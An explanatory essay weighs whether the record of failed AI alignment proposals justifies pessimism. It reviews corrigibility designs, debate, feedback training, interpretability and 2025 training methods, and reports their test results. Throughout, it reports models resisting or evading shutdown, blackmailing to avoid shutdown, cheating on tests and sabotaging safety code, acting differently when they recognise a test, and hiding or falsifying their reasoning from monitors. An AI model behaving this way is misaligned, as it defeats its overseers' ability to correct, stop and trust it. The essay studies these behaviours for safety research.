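# When a record of failed safety proposals justifies pessimism about AI alignment

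## What is the argument from failed proposals, and what does it claim?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check its work. A person can read most of what today's chatbots and coding agents produce, notice faults and report them to the developer. Alignment is harder for a superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, because people could not follow much of what it did and might be unable to undo its mistakes. Some researchers think one such mistake could kill everyone.

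Researchers have worked on AI alignment for about twenty-five years, and much of that work consists of proposals. A proposal is a stated method for making AI systems safe or aligned, specific enough to criticise or test. "Teach the machine to be kind" is too vague to count. One proposal is to run the machine in a sealed environment, cut off from the internet, and study what it produces. Critics object that a very capable system could write its output to manipulate whoever studies it. Most proposals have met some objection. The record is the list of past proposals and the verdict on each. It is discouraging enough that some people conclude nobody will solve the problem, or nobody will solve it soon enough.

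### The argument in standard form

Set out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Researchers have made many proposals for aligning advanced AI.
2. All of them, or nearly all, have failed: critics found a flaw, a test went badly, or the proposers gave up.
3. New proposals will resemble the old ones in whatever made the old ones fail.
4. So the next proposal will probably fail too.

The argument is inductive and depends on the premise that future proposals will resemble the ones that failed, which people who argue this way usually leave unstated. Someone whose bus has come late every morning for a year can reasonably expect it to be late tomorrow, unless the company has just bought new buses.

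Even if the next proposal will probably fail, it also doesn't follow that nobody will solve the problem, which is what pessimists generally want to say. Suppose that each new proposal independently has a 5% chance of working. The next one then has a 95% chance of failing, but the chance that at least one of the next fifty works is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. To conclude that nobody will succeed, a pessimist needs a further premise, such as that few attempts remain or that the proposals share a flaw that will make them all fail.

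### Four conclusions

Even then it matters what exactly the pessimist concludes. At least four different claims pass under the name of pessimism about alignment:

- Alignment is impossible in principle. No method exists, however long anyone looks for it.
- Present methods cannot achieve it. A method may exist, but it is not among those that researchers now have.
- Nobody will achieve it in time. People could find the method eventually, but dangerous systems will arrive first.
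- It is not safe to attempt now. Whatever the long-run prospects, developers should not yet build the system in question.

If alignment is impossible, the other three claims follow fairly directly, but they do not imply that it is impossible. Evidence about present methods alone does not show that alignment is impossible.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is a well-known defender of the impossibility claim. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and concludes that this "control problem is not solvable". In *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared the task to building a "perpetual safety machine", as hopeless as a perpetual motion machine. He explained on the podcast The Great Simplification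 (2026) that the controls would have to work without ever failing, however capable the AI became and whoever attacked it.

That is a very demanding standard. Yampolskiy reports that some colleagues are unimpressed by his result because everyone knows that no software is perfectly safe. He grants that people can make AI safer, but replies that anything short of complete safety is too little when extinction is at stake. But a reader who would settle for a small remaining risk can accept that perfect control is impossible and still think alignment is achievable. Yampolskiy does appeal to the record of failed proposals, telling The Great Simplification that he knows of no proposed solution "that can scale". His case rests mainly, though, on separate arguments that each tool needed for control, such as predicting or verifying what the system will do, is unattainable. He spent almost a decade working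 through them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle, though readers often think he does. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.) He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He compares this to the history of neural networks, most of which relied for decades on the sigmoid, a fragile mathematical function that trained badly in networks of many layers. It took researchers decades to replace it with a simpler function that worked better, which returns its input or zero, whichever is larger.

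Yudkowsky concludes that researchers are not on track to solve alignment before time runs out, and that they have to get it right "on the first critical try", meaning the first use of a system so capable that nobody could undo a failure. The time limit comes from competition, because he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He asks for far less than Yampolskiy does, and would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. So two of the most quoted pessimists disagree about whether a solution exists and what would count as one.

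Yudkowsky also holds that present methods are inadequate, but so do many of his opponents. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an optimist. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026), subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", still calls the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem for which many current approaches will not work in the same way. A pessimist who shows only that present methods are inadequate has therefore shown something the optimists already believe.

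The claim about time depends on what people do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. He says risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, the record of a few researchers working with little money is a poor guide to what a larger effort would achieve.

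The remaining claim is that nobody should build such a system now. Yampolskiy holds the strongest version and wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence. Anthropic, a leading developer, has committed itself to a conditional version. Its 2023 *Core views on AI safety* divides the possibilities into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". The document also contains the argument from failed proposals almost word for word: in that scenario, the failure of the company's safety techniques "will be a key indicator that AI safety is insoluble". Anthropic also warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A run of successes would therefore be weaker evidence than a run of failures.

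### Arguments that need no record

Most of the case for pessimism does not depend on the record of failed proposals. Yudkowsky could make most of his arguments even if nobody had ever proposed a safety method. Whether or not they are sound, they are direct arguments that alignment is hard. He argues, for example, that developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and marking them as wrong, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He also argues that human raters make systematic errors, which a system trained on their ratings learns along with their preferences.

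Yudkowsky appeals to the record in only a few places. In one, he discusses a pivotal act, a single large task, done with an AI, that stops everyone else from building an unaligned one. He writes that nobody has named a pivotal act that a system too weak to be dangerous could perform, "and not for want of people looking". In another, he discusses corrigibility, the property of letting people correct the system or switch it off. Researchers at MIRI "tried and failed" to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. Even here the failures are only supporting evidence, because he also explains each one directly. He argues that stopping every rival takes a great deal of power, and that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

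Unlike the direct arguments, the argument from failed proposals can be used by an outsider. Judging whether good behaviour will carry over from training to deployment takes technical knowledge, but anyone can notice that a field keeps announcing solutions and withdrawing them. However, a bare count of failures doesn't explain why they happened, so it can't be used to tell whether a new proposal is exempt. The argument also risks counting the same evidence twice. If ten proposals failed because human raters make mistakes, then the fallibility of raters and the ten failures are largely one piece of evidence, and someone already persuaded by the direct argument should not become much more pessimistic on hearing about the failures.

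### What the failures might show instead

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which disputes the inference from the record. He writes that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility "is not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He adds that society as a whole had spent very little effort on alignment, and concludes that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is".

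He also says Yudkowsky makes a logical mistake by moving from pessimism about solving a problem easily to pessimism about solving it at all. Showing that one way of using interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internal workings) would fail doesn't show that every way would, and future researchers can choose which way to use. To argue against the whole line of research, a critic has to address its strongest existing form and then ask whether the objection would still hold as people learn more.

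This seems right about MIRI, which was a small group with an unusual approach. The point about total effort is weaker now, since the field has grown a great deal since 2022. In his post, Christiano still agrees that AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that no current plan is likely to work without much revision. He notes that researchers in other fields tend to pick problems that look just within reach, whereas alignment became a research problem because it mattered, and nobody has made sure that it can be solved.

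A different reply is that engineers normally learn through failure. One commenter on a 2025 essay by Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, pointed out that when a bridge falls, engineers apply the lesson to the next one. Leike supplies the best evidence for this view. In tests of several prominent models from early 2025, some deceived their users or cheated on programming tasks, and most would resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers wrote training data aimed at the blackmail, and its measured rate dropped to essentially zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, and in later models. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved on a broader test, in which one AI tries to provoke misconduct and another judges the result. Leike calls this test very imperfect, though the best available.

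On this reading, each failed proposal is a step toward a working method, and a long list of them is a sign of progress. How much optimism this supports depends on whether someone has to repair each failure and whether the repairs keep pace with the rising stakes. Christiano doubts the first, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment and so won't have to solve it until it is too late. On the second, according to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that this bore out a prediction he had published in 2012, but an engineer could treat the same event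 as another fault to fix.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

Much of this disagreement is about degree, as a chart by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, shows. Olah marked five levels of difficulty along a line: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. (P versus NP is an open question in computer science about whether every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly.) People differ in how much probability they put on each part of the line.

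Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the essay that prompted the remark about bridges, uses the chart to explain how hard he thinks alignment is. Hubinger writes that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, the problem is at the trivial or steam-engine end, and he expects them to manage it. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty is quite possible and is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as hard as P versus NP. He keeps the hard levels open because the failures researchers had found by then were easy to detect, often because the models wrote out their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. Researchers had been handling an easy version of the problem, so their successes and failures reveal little about the hard version, which weakens the arguments of both optimists and pessimists.

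*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to quantify the levels with rough estimates of the working years people have put into each problem. AI models drew up the estimates for the post.

| Problem | Person-years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Reasonably safe engines |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million | Six Moon landings in seven attempts |
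| P versus NP, since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 | Still open |
| AI safety and alignment, since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 | Still open |

P versus NP has taken less work than steam engine safety, although it sits two marks further along the scale. Up to Apollo, the scale roughly measures effort. Beyond Apollo, as the post points out, it measures how much a problem needs a new idea that more money and staff won't necessarily produce. An Apollo-sized problem calls for a very large budget, while a problem like P versus NP would, according to the post, make a pause in AI development the only rational course. The author is fairly hopeful about the difficulty of alignment, guessing that it is harder than steam engines and probably easier than Apollo, but also guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done and will very likely not be finished in time.

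Alignment may be dangerous even if it falls at the easy end of the scale. Michael Dickens's *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and is said to have driven it into a wall. Later builders could add brakes, but if the first crash had killed everyone, a problem of ordinary difficulty would have been fatal. Commenters objected that Olah's chart, read fairly, already counts the lack of second chances as part of the difficulty. If they are right, alignment belongs closer to the hard end of the scale than the engineering alone would suggest. In either case, Dickens's example supports the conclusion that developers should not build such a system yet, and that support doesn't depend on how many proposals have failed.

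The person-year estimates can also be used to gauge roughly how much evidence the record provides. A figure near the middle of the range for alignment is 10,000 person-years. Steam engine safety had received that much work by the 1880s and was nearly solved, so the lack of an alignment solution today is evidence against the steam-engine level of difficulty, and stronger evidence against "trivial". Rocketry reached the same total around 1950, nineteen years before the Moon landing. At this stage, a field would have no solution whether its problem was as hard as Apollo, as hard as P versus NP, or impossible. All three possibilities predict the same failures, so the record alone gives almost no reason to prefer one of them to the others.

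## What has been proposed, and how has each proposal fared?

The work behind those totals includes dozens of proposals, but seven are enough to show the main approaches and their main problems. The older ones are mathematical designs for agents that nobody had built, and the newer ones change how companies train commercial models. The selection omits much, including the entries to Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a contest for ways to make a model report what it knows.

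### Agents that accept being switched off

A developer who can always switch a system off can survive most other mistakes. As Yudkowsky points out, though, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether a designer could remove that reason. They wanted an agent that would:

1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button;
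2. have no incentive to prevent the press;
3. have no incentive to cause the press;
4. build other agents or programs only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the agent one scoring rule for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, and switches from the first to the second when someone presses a button. The rewards then have to match. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from finishing its work. If shutting down is worth 4 points, the agent gains by stopping people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 15, the agent gains by getting them to press it, and might do harm on purpose so that its programmers shut it down.

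Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had devised, keeps the two sides equal by adding a correction to the shutdown score. For a first action *a*, the correction is:

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press, a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press, a]

Here U<sub>N</sub> is the normal score, U<sub>S</sub> is the shutdown score and E is the expected value. Whatever the agent does first, it expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it seems to gain nothing by interfering.

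The design turned out to have two faults. Suppose the agent writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the stop button would take a little extra time. Leaving that feature out would be disastrous in a shutdown, but the correction makes up for anything the agent loses in a shutdown. The agent therefore won't accept even a slight inconvenience to keep the machines stoppable, so the design fails requirement 4.

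The other fault is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, and it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives it 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown half the time, which violates requirement 3.

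The people who worked out this version of the design also published its refutation. They called the problem wide open, and later work has solved part of it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents an agent design and proves that it meets all five requirements and a sixth, under certain boundary conditions. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which utility indifference secures shutdown. One condition is that people stay vigilant and keep the ability to switch off the agent and anything it has built, which is much of what the design was supposed to provide. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts deference to people strictly ahead of the agent's task and limits the chance of a violation even if the agent has learned its values imperfectly. It also contains an impossibility result about agents that an attacker has modified.

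Other researchers have asked how general the difficulty is. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the shutdown button being pressed, even at a cost. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that gives some weight to what people want would respond to it. The theorem leads to a catastrophe only if we assume that the agent cares very little about people's wishes, and Thorstad thinks nobody has properly defended that assumption.

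The theorems also assume that the agent can rank any two outcomes. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a team that includes Thornley, tried to train agents that don't. Their agents should prefer more success to less within a run of a given length, but have no preference between a short run and a long one. An agent plays the same small game many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The training multiplies the reward for each coin by

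λ<sup>a − (i−1)/k</sup>

where λ is 0.9, *i* is the number of the current round, *k* is the number of run lengths on offer and *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length. With two lengths, an agent in round three gets 0.9 times the normal reward if it repeats the length it chose in both earlier rounds, and about 1.11 times the normal reward if it picks the other one. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can in that time.

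On small grids they had not seen before, these agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for neutrality between run lengths and about the same for usefulness. A language model the team trained in a similar way scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness. The researchers also let language models pay to influence when they were shut down. Training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. This is an improvement, but operators could hardly rely on a system that still interferes with its shutdown about a quarter of the time.

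Thorstad objects that the usefulness score compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the run length it chose. An agent that could achieve a hundred times more by running longer would still pick its run length at random. Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from the everyday meaning of usefulness. They chose it because an agent that always prefers the longer run is liable to resist being switched off.

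Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen ordinary models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would switch them off. The three most capable models got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4, made by xAI. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

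In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models. They inserted a stop request into a recorded task and gave the model a tool for checking that the request came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recordings of real developers at work. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set of tasks. Without the checking tool, the rate on that set rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

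Some models made the opposite mistake. When the researchers hid a false stop request in the data for a task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases, while Fable 5 did so in only one. A model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so a high rate of stopping isn't always good.

Standard training, with none of this mathematics, therefore produces models that usually stop when their operator tells them to. Some of the exceptions are mundane, such as a model holding off so that it can submit finished work first. They are still troubling, because in the developers' sessions about 61% of the refusals and delays came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. But none of these tests involved a system with a lot to gain by staying on, the case that worried Soares and colleagues.

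### Agents that are unsure what people want

Another way to make an agent accept the off switch is to give it a reason to want people to use it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed an agent that aims only to satisfy a person's preferences but starts out unsure what they are. If the person reaches for the switch, the agent learns that it was about to do something the person didn't want.

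In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average if the person blocks the plan whenever it is bad. They proved that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the plan could either help or harm the person.

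The incentive to wait shrinks if people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, so the agent should still wait as long as the person errs less than 40% of the time. But an agent that is 95% sure of its plan expects 9 from acting at once and 9.5 − 10*q* from waiting, so it will go ahead if the person errs more than 5% of the time. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The danger, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also describes, is an agent that is too certain about what people want.

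The most damaging objection is that programmers can make mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a similar game in which there is a 10% chance that the agent's scoring formula has a plus sign where there should be a minus. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for this approach.) In half of those cases, the agent does something that makes the person lose 50, and it ignores every order to stop because its faulty formula gives it no reason to obey. That happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so it would be better not to run the agent at all.

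In Carey's example, a hard-wired off switch makes the agent worth running again, but only until the agent finds a way round it. Carey argues that the switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right, because people need it precisely when everything else has gone wrong. Soares and colleagues had given a cruder example of the same problem. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and unsure what satisfies them, might learn which drugs work best and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

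Research on the idea continues. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a proof that even an agent with the right aims may resist shutdown if it has private information. It also cites a method that solves assistance games, the general form of this problem, in a version of Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal, but concedes that the strongest counterargument is the case of an agent unsure of its goal. So the theorem still holds under its assumptions, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that a very capable system meets them.

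### Debate between AIs

An off switch is useful only if people can tell when to use it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Each system attacks the weakest step in the other's case, so the argument narrows until it reaches a claim a person can check. The researchers hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie. In a small experiment, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without them.

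Beth Barnes and Christiano described the main problem, known as the obfuscated-arguments problem, in 2020 after trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong, and the judge can't tell this honest complaint from a bluff.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered an answer in 2025 with a version of debate in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those estimates. Nobody knows how many important arguments meet that condition.

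Experiments on language models have given encouraging results on fairly easy versions of the problem. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, against 60% without a debate. But the debaters could give the judge the missing information by quoting the story. A person judging a superintelligence would lack understanding, which quotations may not supply. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger wrote that models were only just becoming capable enough for methods of this general kind to start working.

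### Training on human feedback

Developers of commercial models took a simpler route. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict the answers, then used its predictions as the reward for training another system. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

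OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2022, and raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers then used it to turn text predictors into useful assistants. The method was meant to teach a goal that people can recognise but not write down, and by that standard it is probably the most successful proposal on the list.

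The weakness of training on human feedback was visible from the start. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be holding the object. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a subtler version in 2024. After such training, a model was no better at answering questions about a long text, but people accepted its wrong answers 24% more often. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it made the model too flattering.

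Developers fix such faults when they notice them. Hubinger says the alignment training of commercial models still relies heavily on people reviewing the results and adjusting the training. He expects this to stop working once the outputs are too complicated to review or the models are good enough at pretending.

### Sparse autoencoders

A developer who could read a model's internal workings would depend less on its answers. Individual artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list, and many of these features correspond to something a person can name. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from its Claude 3 Sonnet model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the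 model mentioned the bridge in almost every response. Researchers hoped to find features for deception or hidden goals in the same way.

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that works directly on the model's raw activity. It did better even on kinds of request that were missing from the training data. The team decided to deprioritise sparse autoencoders.

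That was a fair test of one use of sparse autoencoders. But training a probe takes labelled examples, so a developer has to know what to look for, while a sparse autoencoder can reveal things nobody thought of. In the same month, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported giving a model a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. Hubinger still counts on reading models' internals in some form. He argues that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned during a test, but not obviously better at keeping the pretence out of its own thoughts.

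### Two training methods from 2025

Models in training sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing it. Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat like this could also start to misbehave elsewhere, and even sabotage code for safety research. Inoculation prompting, which two groups of researchers had described a month earlier, counters this by having the developer tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. It probably works because a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to see itself as a rule-breaker.

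In Anthropic's experiment, changing one line in the instructions reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Anthropic has used the method in training Claude. It works on present models, but it only limits the spread of a bad habit, and a developer has to know about the habit to write the line.

The other method is training models against covert behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published it in September 2025. They wrote a short set of principles that forbade withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task, and trained two OpenAI models to reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

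Some of the thirtyfold reduction may disappear when a model believes nobody is watching. The trained models recognised more often that they were in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. If the full reduction held outside tests, it would be one of the best results in the field. The researchers could study the effect of test awareness only because the models wrote out their reasoning in a form people could read.

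### Sorting and counting the verdicts

These results fall into five kinds. A proposal may have been refuted for its stated aim, replaced by something better, or partly successful. It may work on present systems, or it may be untested where it is needed, on systems whose output people can't check.

| Proposal | Best result | Main problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Removes simple incentives to interfere with the button | The agent won't keep its creations stoppable, and may press the button itself | Refuted for its stated aim |
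| Uncertainty about preferences | Proof that the agent should defer to a rational person | Fails if the scoring formula contains an error | Partly successful |
| Debate | Human judges 88% accurate, up from 60% | Long arguments with flaws nobody can locate | Untested at the strength required |
| Human feedback | Basis of today's assistants | Rewards whatever convinces the rater | Works on present systems |
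| Sparse autoencoders | Millions of features, many of them readable | A simpler method detected harmful requests better | Superseded |
| Inoculation prompting | 75–90% less wider misbehaviour | Leaves the original cheating in place | Works on present systems |
| Training against covert behaviour | From 13% to 0.4% in o3 | Models may behave well because they recognise the test | Partly successful |

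Some of these verdicts are debatable. Sparse autoencoders still have uses, so "partly successful" would also be fair. The first row covers only utility indifference. A newer proposal, training agents to be neutral about how long they run, would count as untested at the strength required.

A strict count treats a proposal as failed until somebody shows that it would hold on the first critical try, the standard Yudkowsky sets in his essay for MIRI. He warns that problems developers fix in weaker systems "may recur after being suppressed by a first patch". By this count, all seven proposals have failed. A lenient count includes only proposals that somebody has refuted for their stated aim, which gives one failure, or two if the superseded proposal is added. The same record can therefore give a failure rate as high as 100% or as low as 14%.

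Neither figure is much use by itself. Nobody has had a superintelligence to test a method on, so any proposal would fail the strict count today, including one that will eventually work. The lenient count is too easy to pass for proposals with modest aims. Inoculation prompting does what its inventors said it would, but ten successes of that size might still leave alignment unsolved.

On a rough reading, four of the proposals have a weakness that should get worse as systems improve. Raters will understand less of what they are rating, models will get better at recognising tests, dishonest debaters will be able to build longer arguments, and an agent that is confident it knows best will see less reason to defer. These weaknesses give pessimists a better argument than either total does, but the argument depends on why the methods fall short and hardly at all on how many there are.

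### How developers judge their newest models

The verdict "works on present systems" also applies only to the systems that existed when it was given. In late 2025 Hubinger considered most current language models "pretty well aligned", and thought people could still understand the models' behaviour by reading through it. In September 2026, when his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Hubinger publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger had already written in his essay that the hard part was still to come, so he may have changed his mind mainly about how soon it would arrive. In the same week Fortune (2026) quoted the researcher Samuel Marks as saying that developers could still only "nudge" their models towards better behaviour and could not align them dependably.

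Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests and that researchers had found no technical solution. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

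Mills writes that companies now get much of their progress from rewarding models for passing tests, and that more capable models are better at cheating on those tests. Her sources also say that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. If that is right, the readable reasoning that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to interpret their results is less reliable.

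These accounts are anonymous and don't show how many employees hold each view. Companies can also hold a model back for other reasons. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI delayed its Astra model that month because it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Such capabilities can make a model too dangerous to release even if it does exactly what its users intend. By September OpenAI was preparing a broad release, with the strongest cyberattack capabilities limited at first to trusted testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

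The companies had also disagreed in public about how serious the situation was. When OpenAI slowed Astra, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave both companies a D+ for existential safety in its summer 2026 index, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The index grades a company's policies and practices and doesn't certify individual models.

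In reply to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. It also disputed that a company can solve the problem by keeping its strongest models for its own staff. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson said, adding that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

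## How much should a run of failures lower the odds of success?

On the strict count, all seven proposals have failed. The more likely a proposal was to work, the more its failure should lower anyone's hopes. If a locksmith who opens nine locks out of ten can't open your front door, the lock is probably unusual, but you would learn almost nothing about it from a neighbour who tried a hairpin and failed.

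Bayesian updating puts numbers on that difference. It starts from a prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence, and calculates what the probability should be afterwards.

### A letter in a desk

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function in a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) explains the method with a lost letter. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and somewhere else 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, all equally likely. You open the first drawer and the letter isn't there. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk?

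This is easiest to work out with 100 such letters. Eighty are in the desk, ten to a drawer, and 20 are elsewhere. An empty first drawer rules out ten. Of the remaining 90, 70 are in the desk, so the probability that the letter is in the desk is 70/90, or 78%. After four empty drawers it is 40/60, or 67%, and after seven it is 10/30, or 33%. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives the general formula for *n* empty drawers, (8 − n)/(10 − n), and explains it by treating the letters that went astray as if they were in two extra, locked drawers.

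Meanwhile, the chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 11% after one empty drawer, 17% after four and 33% after seven. So a searcher can reasonably become less confident that the letter is in the desk and still become more eager to open the next drawer.

Falk and colleagues also discuss a Sherlock Holmes story in which a pearl is hidden in one of six plaster busts. A thief breaks the first five, and Holmes grows more confident each time that the next bust will contain the pearl. He smashes the last one and finds the pearl. His confidence makes sense only because he was certain from the start that one of the busts contained it. Someone who initially gave his theory a 50% chance would, after five empty busts, have put the chance of finding the pearl in the last one at one in seven.

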